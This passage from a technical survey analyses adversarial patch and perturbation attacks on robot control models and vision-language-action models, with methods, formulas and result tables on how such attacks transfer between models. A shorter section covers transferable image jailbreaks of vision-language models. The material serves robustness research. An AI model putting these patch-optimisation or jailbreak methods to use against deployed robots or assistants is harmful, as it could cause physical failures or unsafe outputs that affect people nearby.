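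Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC resists the attack on Lift because it chooses actions with some randomness. IBC compares many random candidates, so a fixed perturbation may distort its scores for some of them and still leave a good one. Diffusion Policy also starts from random numbers, but it collapsed on two tasks. They attribute this to the fixed perturbation entering every noise-removing step and shifting the result consistently. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* gives a similar explanation for why its stored patterns could steer diffusion policies under three sampling methods: the repeated steps can't correct an error in the image that guides them.

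This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to run IBC with fewer candidates, or with the same random numbers every time, and see whether the attack starts to work. Alternatively, IBC may seem robust only because the attack is badly matched to it. The attack raises a loss computed from random alternatives, while the policy chooses its action through several rounds of selection. An attack designed around that selection might do more damage.

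The researchers leave the causes of transfer to future work. Their candidates are shared visual features and similar architectures, loss functions and behaviour on the task.

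## Patches and objects placed in view of language-guided robots

The robot policies in the previous section each learned a single task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can do many. It receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. A single adversarial pattern might therefore disrupt all of a VLA's tasks. Researchers have mostly looked for patterns that an attacker could print and leave near the robot.

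### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Most VLAs begin as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from large collections of pictures and text to answer questions about images. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on recordings of robots. OpenVLA, an open model that many attack studies use, works in four stages:

1. A vision encoder turns the picture into features, which are lists of numbers that describe its regions.
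2. A projector converts the features into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model combines them with the instruction.
4. An action head turns the result into seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

OpenVLA produces movements one piece at a time, as a language model produces words. π0 ("pi-zero") and RDT, a model for two-armed robots, instead start with random numbers and refine them into movements in several steps, as Diffusion Policy does. π0's version is called flow matching.

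Most tests of attacks on VLAs use LIBERO, a simulator whose four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) have ten tasks each. The tasks in Long have several stages.

### One pattern for many views

A patch needs no access to the camera's data stream, and it replaces part of the picture instead of adding to it:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · T(p)

Here p is the printed pattern, and T describes how it appears to the camera, including its position, angle and lighting. M is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The attacker is limited to a patch of a certain area, often about 5% of the picture.

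The pattern's position, angle and brightness in the picture, together called T, change whenever the robot or the light moves. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern p that does the most damage on average over many pictures and random choices of T. At each training step, the program draws a new T, pastes p into the picture accordingly and follows the gradient to update p.

This averaging removes details that work from only one viewpoint. Suppose a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, fools a model only if the white stripes land on even columns. Shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white, so the gradients for such stripes cancel over many random positions. Coarser shapes still work after the shift, so training produces those instead.

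T is more realistic in some studies than in others. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) paste the patch at random positions with random skew and rotation. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give it a fixed place in the three-dimensional scene, calculate its perspective for each of two cameras and hide the parts that lie behind other objects. They also vary its rotation, brightness and contrast.

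A patch can do harm simply by hiding something the robot needs to see. To separate this from the effect of the pattern, a study has to test an ordinary patch of the same size in the same place.

### How UPA-RFAS makes its patch

Earlier patches for VLAs were designed to change the surrogate model's actions directly and often failed on other models. Lu and colleagues' method, UPA-RFAS (universal patch attack via robust feature, attention and semantics), mainly attacks the image features. It uses a surrogate from the OpenVLA family to compute one 50 by 50 pixel patch for 224 by 224 pixel images.

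The main goal is to move the surrogate's image features far from their values on the clean picture. One term increases the sum of the absolute changes, which mostly controls how far the features move. A second, contrastive term mostly controls where they go, by making the patched picture's features point in a different direction from those of its clean version, compared with the features of other patched pictures.

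Before updating the patch, the program also takes eight small steps to find a faint change to the picture, at most 2/255 per pixel, that reduces the patch's effect on the features. It then holds this change fixed and improves the patch for 50 steps. Work on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer better from slightly robust surrogates. Retraining a VLA to be robust would take a lot of computation, so the program uses the faint changes to imitate a slightly robust surrogate.

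Another term exploits attention, the mechanism by which each word in the instruction draws information from different parts of the picture. The word "cup" might take half its visual information from the region with the cup. UPA-RFAS raises the share that comes from the patch and penalises increases elsewhere. It does this only for the 30% of words that already draw the most information from the picture, assuming that these matter most for the action.

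The last term creates a mismatch between image and instruction by moving the patch's features toward those of phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and away from those of the current instruction.

### The alignment argument

Lu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a patch made on one model should affect another. Write f(x) for the surrogate's features and h(x) for the target's. They assume that a single matrix A roughly converts one into the other:

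h(x) = f(x)A + e(x)

The remainder e(x) may change by at most r when the patch appears. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δf and the target's by Δh, then Δh = Δf·A plus a change no longer than r, and so

‖Δh‖ ≥ s‖Δf‖ − r

where s is the smallest singular value of A, the factor by which A scales the direction that it shrinks most. If s = 0.5 and r = 1, a shift of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a shift of at least 4 in the target. If s = 0.1, the guarantee is zero.

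To support the assumption, the researchers fitted a linear map from surrogate features to target features. It accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's features (R² ≈ 0.654). Some combinations of features also matched almost perfectly between the two models.

These measurements support a partial resemblance, but the bound depends on s and r, and the paper reports neither. The researchers interpret the close matches as a shared subspace with few dimensions. If that is right, A may shrink many other directions almost to nothing, which would make s close to zero, and the bound would then guarantee almost nothing. For the sum of absolute changes, which UPA-RFAS increases, the guaranteed shift is also smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, or 64 times smaller with 4,096 features. Even a large shift in the features need not make the robot fail. The argument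 gives a sensible reason to attack features, but only the experiments can show that the patch transfers.

### What "physical" means in the results

Lu and colleagues tested their patches on OpenVLA-OFT, a model built from OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method. One version was trained on all four LIBERO suites together, and the others were each trained on a single suite. The table gives average task success rates, each from 400 attempts, and compares UPA-RFAS with the best of the earlier patches.

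| Target | Surrogate's training data | No patch | Best earlier patch | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint | simulated | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint | real recordings | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate | simulated | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate | real recordings | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | simulated | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% |
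| π0 | real recordings | 92.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

In the rows the paper labels "physical", the surrogate was trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. The target still performs its tasks in the LIBERO simulator, so its success rate without a patch is the same in both settings. The attack therefore has to carry over from real pictures to simulated ones, which is a demanding test, but the figures don't measure attacks on physical robots. The appendix attributes the weaker "physical" results partly to the way a real robot smooths its movements, but this smoothing can't explain results from a simulator.

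The large drops also occurred on models closely related to the surrogate. On π0, which differs from OpenVLA in architecture, training data and how it produces actions, the patch lowered success by only 6 to 8.5 percentage points. With simulated data, UPA-RFAS beat the best earlier patch on π0 by 2.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 400 attempts each.

The comparisons between models did not include an ordinary patch as a control. In a separate white-box test on OpenVLA, a patch of random noise lowered the success rate from 76.5% to 71.7%, while the UPA-RFAS patches lowered it to below 3%. The researchers placed the patches where they would not hide the objects, so obstruction probably explains little of the related models' drop in performance.

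Their test on a real robot covered only three tasks, each repeated three times, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. They describe this test as qualitative, and it too had no ordinary printed patch for comparison.

### Which parts of the attack matter

The researchers removed one part at a time and repeated the test on the separately fine-tuned models, using the surrogate trained on real recordings. A higher success rate means a weaker attack.

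| Version of the attack | Target's success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.50% |
| Without the small opposing changes | 62.25% |
| Without the attention term | 62.50% |
| Without the mismatch with the instruction | 63.50% |
| Without the sum of feature changes | 64.00% |
| Without the contrastive term | 70.75% |
| Without either feature term | 85.75% |

The features clearly matter, and the contrastive term appears to matter most. Lu and colleagues conclude that every part helps, but with 400 attempts per figure, the difference between two versions typically varies by three or four points by chance, so the effects of the first four removals can't be distinguished from zero.

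Another result is hard to reconcile with this table. When the mismatch term used only direction words such as "left", the target's success rate was 75%, compared with 63.5% with no mismatch term. Either a poor choice of words makes the patch less effective, or results vary more between training runs than the table suggests.

The size of the patch had a much larger effect than most of the design choices. Task success was about 80% with a patch covering 3% of the picture and 21% with one covering 10%. Some of this drop could come from the patch blocking the view, which the researchers didn't rule out by testing ordinary patches at each size.

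### A textured sphere

A flat patch looks different from every angle and can't be seen from the side. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead put their pattern on a sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres. They attacked π0 and RDT on 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including shaking a bottle and opening a microwave.

They computed the texture without gradients from inside the models, using a method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). Let P be the texture and L(P) a loss to be made small, which measures how well the robot does. At each step, the program does the following:

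1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for every number in the texture. Call this list Δ.
2. Run the task with the texture P + cΔ and again with P − cΔ, where c is a small step.
3. Estimate the gradient as Δ · [L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c.
4. Move P a little against this estimate.

Suppose the texture has two numbers and the loss is 3p₁ + p₂, so the true gradient is (3, 1). If Δ is (1, 1), the estimate is (4, 4). If Δ is (1, −1), it is (2, −2). Each is wrong, but their average is exactly (3, 1). Each estimate needs two runs however many numbers the texture has, but the estimates are very noisy. The real texture has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers, and the researchers made 500 updates for each combination of model and task, which took about a week on one graphics processor.

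The loss gives the most weight to task failure, followed by departure from the robot's usual path and sudden changes of direction. A small final term keeps the texture smooth. The printed formulas for task failure and path departure have the wrong sign for this update and would reward success, but this is probably a misprint because the surrounding text describes the intended direction. Random rotation, scaling and lighting during the search serve the same purpose as the random views of a flat patch.

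The easy scenes have a clean table, while the hard ones add random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each task, because its printed averages differ from the calculated ones by up to 2.4 points.

| Model and scenes | No sphere | With the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| π0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% |
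| π0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% |

The sphere lowered each model's success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points. The models kept nearly half of their successes in the easy scenes but only about one in twenty in the hard scenes.

The search alternated between both models and all the tasks, so the sphere is universal across everything it was tested on, but the table has no results for an unseen model or task. The researchers call the attack black-box, but it still requires a lot of access, because the attacker must run the target thousands of times in a simulator.

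Yang and colleagues did not test a plain sphere, although a ball on the table could get in the robot's way or distract the model whatever its texture. Their test of the loss terms allows a rough estimate of this effect. When they optimised the texture only for sudden changes of direction, the sphere lowered success by 8 to 12 points, which includes any harm from the ball's presence. Unless this texture somehow helped the robot, a plain sphere should lower success by no more than that, and most of the full attack's 31 to 40 point drop would be due to the texture.

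The researchers then printed the sphere and placed it in front of a real two-armed robot for five of the tasks. Average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. This physical test is more substantial than Lu and colleagues' nine trials, but the researchers don't give the number of attempts.

In all ten combinations of model and task, the drop in the real world was between 79% and 84% of the drop in the easy simulated scenes. This range is surprisingly narrow for 100 attempts per condition. For RDT picking up a roller, for example, chance alone would typically move the ratio by about 17 points either way. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the narrow range needs an explanation.

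### Obstruction and the choice of pattern

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the controls that the sphere study lacks. The attacker has no VLA, only the public vision-language model from which developers built the target. The patch covers 5% of the image at a random position and disrupts the features that the target inherited from that model. The next table shows average success in LIBERO for the combined attack.

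| Target | No patch | Grey patch | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 48.2% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

On OpenVLA, a blank grey square caused 21 of the 36 points of damage. Without this control, the pattern would have appeared to cause all 36. Random noise did much less harm in Lu and colleagues' white-box test, probably because they kept the patch away from the objects.

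The optimised pattern still added about 15 points on OpenVLA and over 20 on UniVLA. Many companies fine-tune the same few public models, so an attacker could prepare a patch knowing only which of these models a robot's was fine-tuned from. But a patch computed on PaliGemma, which OpenVLA is not derived from, did no better against OpenVLA than random noise.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a VLA has to find the robot's own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the features of the real arm and imitates them, so that the model plans from the wrong place. With a patch made on one version of OpenVLA, the other OpenVLA models failed almost every time. Three of four UniVLA models failed between 81% and 100% of the time, compared with 2% to 7% without a patch. The fourth failed 25% of the time, and four versions of another model, CronusVLA,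 failed only 12% to 28% of the time.

An ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate of the original OpenVLA model from 16% to 66%, while random noise raised it to 27%. This supports the explanation that patches disrupt OpenVLA by looking like a robot arm. On UniVLA and CronusVLA, however, the arm picture did hardly more harm than noise. Looking like an arm to a person is therefore not enough to disrupt these models, and the successful attacks on UniVLA must depend on details that the optimisation added.

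### Whether π0 and its successor resist patches

Neither UPA-RFAS nor the patches of Pang and colleagues had much effect on the flow-matching models π0 and π0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed π0.5 so much that it no longer resembles the model it came from, and that the repeated steps that turn random numbers into movements smooth out the disturbance. If the second explanation is right, such models would be robust against patches in general.

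Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, provide strong evidence against it. At each step, a flow-matching model predicts a direction v from the current numbers a and the observation o, and moves a fraction 1/K of the way along it:

a ← a + v(a, o)/K

With white-box access, Tae and Lee computed a patch that changes v as much as possible at the first step. The patch is the same for every task and covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image, over the gripper. In LIBERO, π0 failed 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and π0.5 also failed nearly all of its tasks. An error in the first step alters the input to every later step, so the error can grow.

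In Tae and Lee's experiments, a patch of the same size in the same place, but optimised for one of the last four of the ten steps, caused almost no failures. Both patches hide the same part of the view, so the damage came from the pattern. Attacking the first three steps together produced a failure rate of 77.5%, lower than attacking the first step alone. Tae and Lee found that different steps pull the patch in conflicting directions, so the gradients partly cancel.

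π0's earlier resistance thus seems to come from a poor match between the surrogate and the target. Liu and colleagues support this with an attack that didn't use π0's weights. Their surrogate was FastWAM, a "world action model", meaning a robot model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. They computed a patch that changes FastWAM's last internal features before the action, and placed it under the object the robot had to handle. They also recomputed the UPA-RFAS patch on FastWAM, using the same size and position.

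| Target | No patch | Random pattern | UPA-RFAS | Liu and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.0% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 49.0% | 24.3% |

With UPA-RFAS, π0's success rate was 49% here, compared with 86% when Lu and colleagues computed the patch on OpenVLA. A transferred patch can therefore lower π0's success rate by more than the small drop in the original study. The surrogate and the patch's size and position all changed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

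Liu and colleagues' own patch was most effective under the object, where π0's success rate was 24%, compared with 50% to 77% when the patch was at three other places on the table. The patch is universal across tasks and models, but the attacker still has to know where to put it. At 25 centimetres square, it would also be obvious to anyone in the room. *Hidden in Plain Sight* addresses this visibility with a natural-looking patch meant to drive the robot towards an action the attacker chooses.

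Because the patch's effect depends on its position, an attacker can also choose which object to target. In six tasks that involved moving two objects, Liu and colleagues shifted the patch from under the first object to under the second. The five models, including FastWAM, succeeded in only 10 of 300 attempts. In 87% of the failures, the robot handled the first object correctly. The test did not include a random pattern for comparison, so some failures may have happened because the second object was hard to see against a busy background.

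## How well a perturbation made on one model works on another

The patches computed on OpenVLA nearly disabled some closely related models but barely affected π0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found similar differences between models in 2016, in the first paper on universal perturbations. They computed a perturbation on each of six ImageNet classifiers, changing no pixel value by more than 10, and added each one to the inputs of all six. The table shows the fooling rates.

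| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
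| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

Perturbations changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels when applied to networks other than the ones they were made on. A perturbation made on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every network, and the researchers concluded that it would probably fool an unknown network too. But all six networks had learned the same 1,000 labels from the same collection of photographs, so the researchers tested whether perturbations work on different architectures, but not whether they work on networks trained on different data.

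How well a perturbation transfers between two networks also depends on the direction. VGG-16's perturbation changed 63.4% of VGG-F's labels, while VGG-F's changed 42.1% of VGG-16's, partly because VGG-F is easier to fool. As a share of the rate each target's own perturbation achieves, the figures are 68% and 54%, so a smaller gap remains. A high fooling rate on the original network also didn't predict success on others. VGG-F and CaffeNet were the easiest networks to fool with their own perturbations, but those perturbations averaged only about 50% on the other networks, compared with 62% for VGG-16's and 61% for VGG-19's.

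The table has no comparison with random noise. Elsewhere in the study, random vectors of length 2,000 changed 10% of CaffeNet's labels, but the perturbations in the table can be nearly twice as long. Noise probably accounts for a small part of these figures, though the study doesn't measure how much.

### Four questions

Researchers use "transfer" for answers to at least four different questions:

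1. Does the perturbation work on inputs that the attacker did not use to compute it?
2. Does it work on a retrained or fine-tuned copy, which has the same architecture but different weights?
3. Does it work on a model with another architecture?
4. Does it work in another task or setting, such as on pictures from a simulator when the attacker used real ones?

Testing one kind of transfer doesn't show much about the others. Tekgul and colleagues, for example, tested their stored perturbations in new games but not on other agents. Many tests also change several things at once. Lu and colleagues moved a patch from OpenVLA to a fine-tuned relative and from real recordings to a simulator, which changed both the weights and the setting. If an attack weakens in such a test, it is unclear which change was responsible.

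### Measuring transfer

A transferred perturbation needs three comparisons. The target's normal performance shows how much it could lose. Random noise of the same length shows how much of the loss any disturbance would cause, and a perturbation computed on the target itself shows what an attacker with its weights could achieve. For a robot's task success rate S, the share of the white-box effect retained beyond noise is

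share retained = (S_noise − S_transferred) / (S_noise − S_white-box)

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts normally, 80% under noise, 50% under a transferred perturbation and 20% under a perturbation computed on its own policy. The share retained is (80 − 50)/(80 − 20) = 50%. Measuring from normal performance instead would give (90 − 50)/(90 − 20) = 57%. If the robot were more fragile and noise alone lowered its success to 55%, the same transferred perturbation would retain only (55 − 50)/(55 − 20) = 14%. (For fooling rates, which rise under attack, both subtractions run the other way.)

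The ratio becomes unreliable when the white-box attack has little more effect than noise, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also exceed 100%, because the white-box algorithm may not find the best perturbation.

Success rates also depend on how much error the task tolerates. Suppose a perturbation computed on a robot's own policy makes the gripper miss by 3 centimetres, and a transferred one by 1 centimetre. Measured by failures, the transferred perturbation retains none of the effect if the task tolerates an error of 2 centimetres, but all of it if the task tolerates only half a centimetre. Reporting the error in the robot's movements alongside its success rate would separate the strength of the perturbation from the difficulty of the task.

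### The cases side by side

The next table compares the main attacks on controllers and radio systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) predates all of them and used black-box universal perturbations against classifiers that recognise how a signal carries its data.

| Study | Computed on | Used on | Access | Shared | Measured effect |
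|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tekgul and colleagues | copy of a Pong agent | the same agent, new games | white-box | all weights | return from 21 to −21 |
| Millán Santos and colleagues | larger surrogate | power-allocation network | black-box | task | up to 40% of allocations infeasible (white-box: 60%) |
| Ma and colleagues | data from ten radios | classifier for ten other radios | black-box | radio standard | 81.7% of packets misidentified |
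| Gajjar and colleagues | DenseNet | jamming detector | black-box | recorded inputs and decisions | accuracy 37% (target's architecture: 36%) |
| Kalra and colleagues | Diffusion Policy | Vanilla BC on Square | black-box | task, encoder design | success 4% (noise: 64%) |
| Kalra and colleagues | Vanilla BC | Diffusion Policy on Square | black-box | task, encoder design | success 93% (noise: 96%) |
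| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | black-box | base model | success from 98% to 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | π0 | black-box | type of task | success from 92% to 86% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | π0 | black-box | type of task | success 24% (random pattern: 76%) |

In the two robot-arm rows, the transferred perturbation retains 94% of the white-box effect in one case and 3% in the other. Most of the other studies lack either a noise control or a white-box result on the same target, so this share can't be calculated for them.

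The strongest transfer result on robots, on OpenVLA-OFT, involved models with a common base model. Perturbations can also transfer without one, since the patch made on FastWAM disabled π0 in most attempts. Similar outputs don't guarantee transfer, as the jamming detector's ResNet surrogate showed.

How much error a task tolerates also seems to matter. Between retrained copies of Vanilla BC, the share retained was 25% on Lift, which tolerates more error, 97% on Can and 89% on Square. These shares are probably a little too high, because the noise in that study was shorter than the perturbations, but that doesn't explain the large gap between Lift and the other two tasks.

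### Driving planners with a common encoder

A test on driving software gives weaker evidence that shared parts help an attacker. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that each score a fixed list of candidate paths and follow the highest-scoring one. Three belong to the GTRS family and use the same image encoder design. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, has a different encoder and shrinks the camera images to a quarter as many pixels.

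The researchers computed one perturbation on each planner and added it to every front-camera image. Transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family was close to zero. Within the family, the perturbation from GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score from 0.86 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is best. The perturbation from GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.87 to 0.81.

Bouzidi and colleagues call the first transfer slightly better than the second. The difference is larger relative to the white-box attacks, in which a perturbation made on the target model itself lowered GTRS-Dense's score only to 0.57 but GTRS-DP's to 0.09. The transferred perturbations kept only about 29% of the white-box effect on GTRS-Dense and 9% on GTRS-DP, even though the two models share an encoder design. These percentages are not corrected for noise because the study doesn't provide a correction.

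Even these small effects are uncertain. The published collision rates in this test are all multiples of 1/79, which suggests that the test used only 79 scenes. Both perturbations lowered the score of the third family member, GTRS-Aug, by 0.03, the same drop as if two or three perfect scores fell to zero. The study still reports a 100% success rate for these attacks because it counts any fall in the score as a success.

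Weak transfer between related driving networks is not unusual. *UniAda* reports that its perturbations, computed on a network called CILRS, transferred weakly to the related CILR, and that the two methods it was compared with did no better.

### After fine-tuning or further training

An attacker may know which public model a developer started from but not have the fine-tuned weights. *FLARE*, the study of stolen game agents, found that even light retraining could stop most of the smallest perturbations from working, but few of the larger ones. More recent work on robots and other models also gives mixed results.

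*TRAP* (2026) reports "a certain degree of transferability" for patches between versions of the same robot model. It argues that an attacker could use a public model to prepare a patch for a private, fine-tuned one. But its test on the MolmoAct model was in the opposite direction, applying a patch made on a fine-tuned version to the original. How well a patch transfers often depends on the direction, so this is only indirect evidence for the threat the paper describes.

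*TransferBreaker* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, distinguishes perturbations that survive fine-tuning from weaknesses specific to one pair of models. The distinction matters to an attacker because a perturbation that works on one fine-tuned model may fail on a later one made from the same base.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested images designed to make vision-language models answer requests that they should refuse. An image computed on one model after one pass through the training data scored about 87.5% on a measure of harmful answers. After the model had completed three passes, the same image scored about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. About a sixth of the added effect remained, although the architecture and the training data had not changed.

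In tests on more than 40 models, adversarial images made on one model worked on many different requests to that model but seldom on any other model. Transfer was no better when two models shared an image encoder or language model. Between models that started from identical weights, the images transferred partially when one model was trained on additional data, but not at all when one was trained in two stages instead of one.

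These results look very different from the near-total failure of OpenVLA-OFT, but the attackers had different goals. The images had to steer a model towards a particular kind of answer, while a patch meant only to make a robot fail can succeed by disturbing its movements in almost any direction. Large patches can also change pixels without limit. A low transfer rate for precise steering is therefore weak evidence that simple disruption will transfer poorly too.

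Later work has made some progress on steering. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much better transfer and attributes the earlier failures to images that overfitted to the surrogate model.

### Using many surrogates at once

One way to avoid overfitting is to compute the perturbation on several surrogates together. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Transfer Attacks* with up to 64 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP's image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and many vision-language models reuse such an encoder.

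For each surrogate encoder fᵢ, the attack tries to make the embedding of the perturbed picture unlike that of the original. It looks for the v within the budget that makes this average, taken over k surrogates and many pictures, as small as possible:

(1/k) Σ similarity( fᵢ(x + v), fᵢ(x) )

Computing gradients through 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the program selects a few each time. It ranks them by

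Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity for encoder i, nᵢ is how often the program has selected it, and n is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that v has not yet fooled, and the second favours those that the program has seldom tried.

Huang and colleagues tested their perturbations on nine encoders that they had not used as surrogates and eight image collections, with no pixel changing by more than 12/255. They measured the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% loss. The average loss rose from 48.4% with one surrogate to 69.2% with a pool of 16, then more slowly to 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64.

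The researchers' own comparison suggests that the variety of surrogates contributes more to the attack's success than the rule for selecting them, which they credit as the main reason. Choosing at random from a pool of 16 already gave a loss of 66.9%, providing 18.5 of the 20.8 percentage points gained over a single surrogate. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.

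The same perturbations were less reliable on four complete vision-language models, which had to describe pictures or answer questions about them. With 64 surrogates, the relative loss ranged from 4% to 67%, and in five of the 16 tests it was lower than with 32. Perturbations that transfer better between image encoders therefore don't always transfer better to systems built on those encoders.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports high transfer between all pairs of seven models that analyse images of tissue. It also describes a trade-off in which using more surrogates spreads the damage over more models, while using fewer allows more damage to a particular model, as expected when one perturbation with a fixed size limit has to work on them all.

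Computing a perturbation on more surrogate models does not always make it transfer better. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten small image classifiers with the same architecture, differing only in the random numbers at the start of training. They computed targeted universal perturbations on one, three, five or seven of them. The perturbations worked nearly as well on the remaining classifiers as on the surrogates, and the number of surrogates made no clear difference.

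The likely reason is that a single surrogate was already almost enough, whereas the CLIP encoders differed in architecture, size and training data. The test was also easy, because each perturbation had to work on pictures from only one class and the smallest budget was 0.25. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that budget allowed every pixel to change by a quarter of its range.

The study of over 40 vision-language models by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that transfer depends on which surrogate models are used as well as how many. Images computed on eight varied models did not transfer to others. But when the eight models were nearly identical to the target, the images transferred strongly to every target except the one trained in two stages. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a private robot controller.

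### Do models learn the same features?

Similar training may lead models to rely on the same features, as suggested earlier for the robot-arm policies. That would also explain the results across ImageNet classifiers and the strong transfer among models related to OpenVLA.

Lu and colleagues' patch lost most of its effect without the loss terms that target features, which is some direct evidence that attacking features helps. An older attack on the robot's actions produced textures that resembled the surrogate robot's gripper, which Lu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the surrogate. Their feature-based patch did not resemble any such object. The loss function also mattered for CLIP, where perturbations made with a loss from an earlier attack transferred less well, even with the same method of selecting surrogates.

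However, two models can represent the same features differently. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first computes two internal numbers, (a, b), and outputs a. The second stores them as (b, a) and outputs its second number. Any change to the input image affects both outputs equally, so a perturbation of the input transfers perfectly. But adding 1 to the first internal number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

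With H internal numbers and a random rotation between the two arrangements, the effect on the second network is typically about 1/√H of the effect on the first, and it is as likely to point the wrong way as the right one. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.6%. In the experiment with ten classifiers, changes applied to internal layers indeed transferred much less well than changes to the picture. (UPA-RFAS is not an attack of this kind, because it uses features to choose the patch but still changes only the picture.)

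The researchers explain the failed transfers between vision-language models the same way. An encoder and a projector turn a picture into internal numbers before the language model receives it, so a perturbed picture may act more like a change inside the model than a change to its input. They found that such attacks could transfer when the models' internal arrangements were closely aligned. OpenVLA has a similar structure, and fine-tuning may leave much of its internal arrangement in place, which could be why related models are so vulnerable. No one has tested this directly on the robot models discussed here.

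Similarity between two models can't by itself explain why perturbations transfer better from one to the other than in reverse. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that earlier research linked transfer to a perturbation's alignment with a model's weights and to the model's complexity. For two linear scores with weights w₁ and w₂, the best perturbation of length ε on the first model is ε·w₁/‖w₁‖. It changes the second score by ε‖w₂‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weight vectors. The second model's own best perturbation changes that score by ε‖w₂‖, so the transferred one achieves a fraction cos θ of that change. This fraction stays the same when the models are swapped.

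Transfer between real models is far from symmetric. A perturbation made on Diffusion Policy had 94% of the possible effect on Vanilla BC, but one made on Vanilla BC had only 3% of the possible effect on Diffusion Policy. Among CLIP encoders, perturbations made on vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and compare them, worked on convolutional networks. Perturbations made on convolutional networks worked poorly on vision transformers.

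Transfer between two models that share a feature can work in only one direction, possibly because one model has more ways to reach the right decision. Suppose model A recognises a cup only by its handle, while model B can use either the handle or the rim. A perturbation that fools B must hide both, so it also fools A. One that fools A may hide only the handle, so B can still recognise the cup by its rim.

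If this is right, perturbations from models that are harder to fool should transfer better, but the evidence is mixed. The vision transformers fit the pattern, since Huang and colleagues describe them as generally more robust. VGG-16 and VGG-19 also fit, because in 2016 they had the lowest fooling rates for their own perturbations, and those perturbations transferred best. But GoogLeNet was nearly as hard to fool, and its perturbation transferred worst. The driving planners don't fit either. GTRS-DP was by far the easiest of its family to fool, yet its perturbation did more damage to GTRS-Dense than GTRS-Dense's perturbation did to GTRS-DP.

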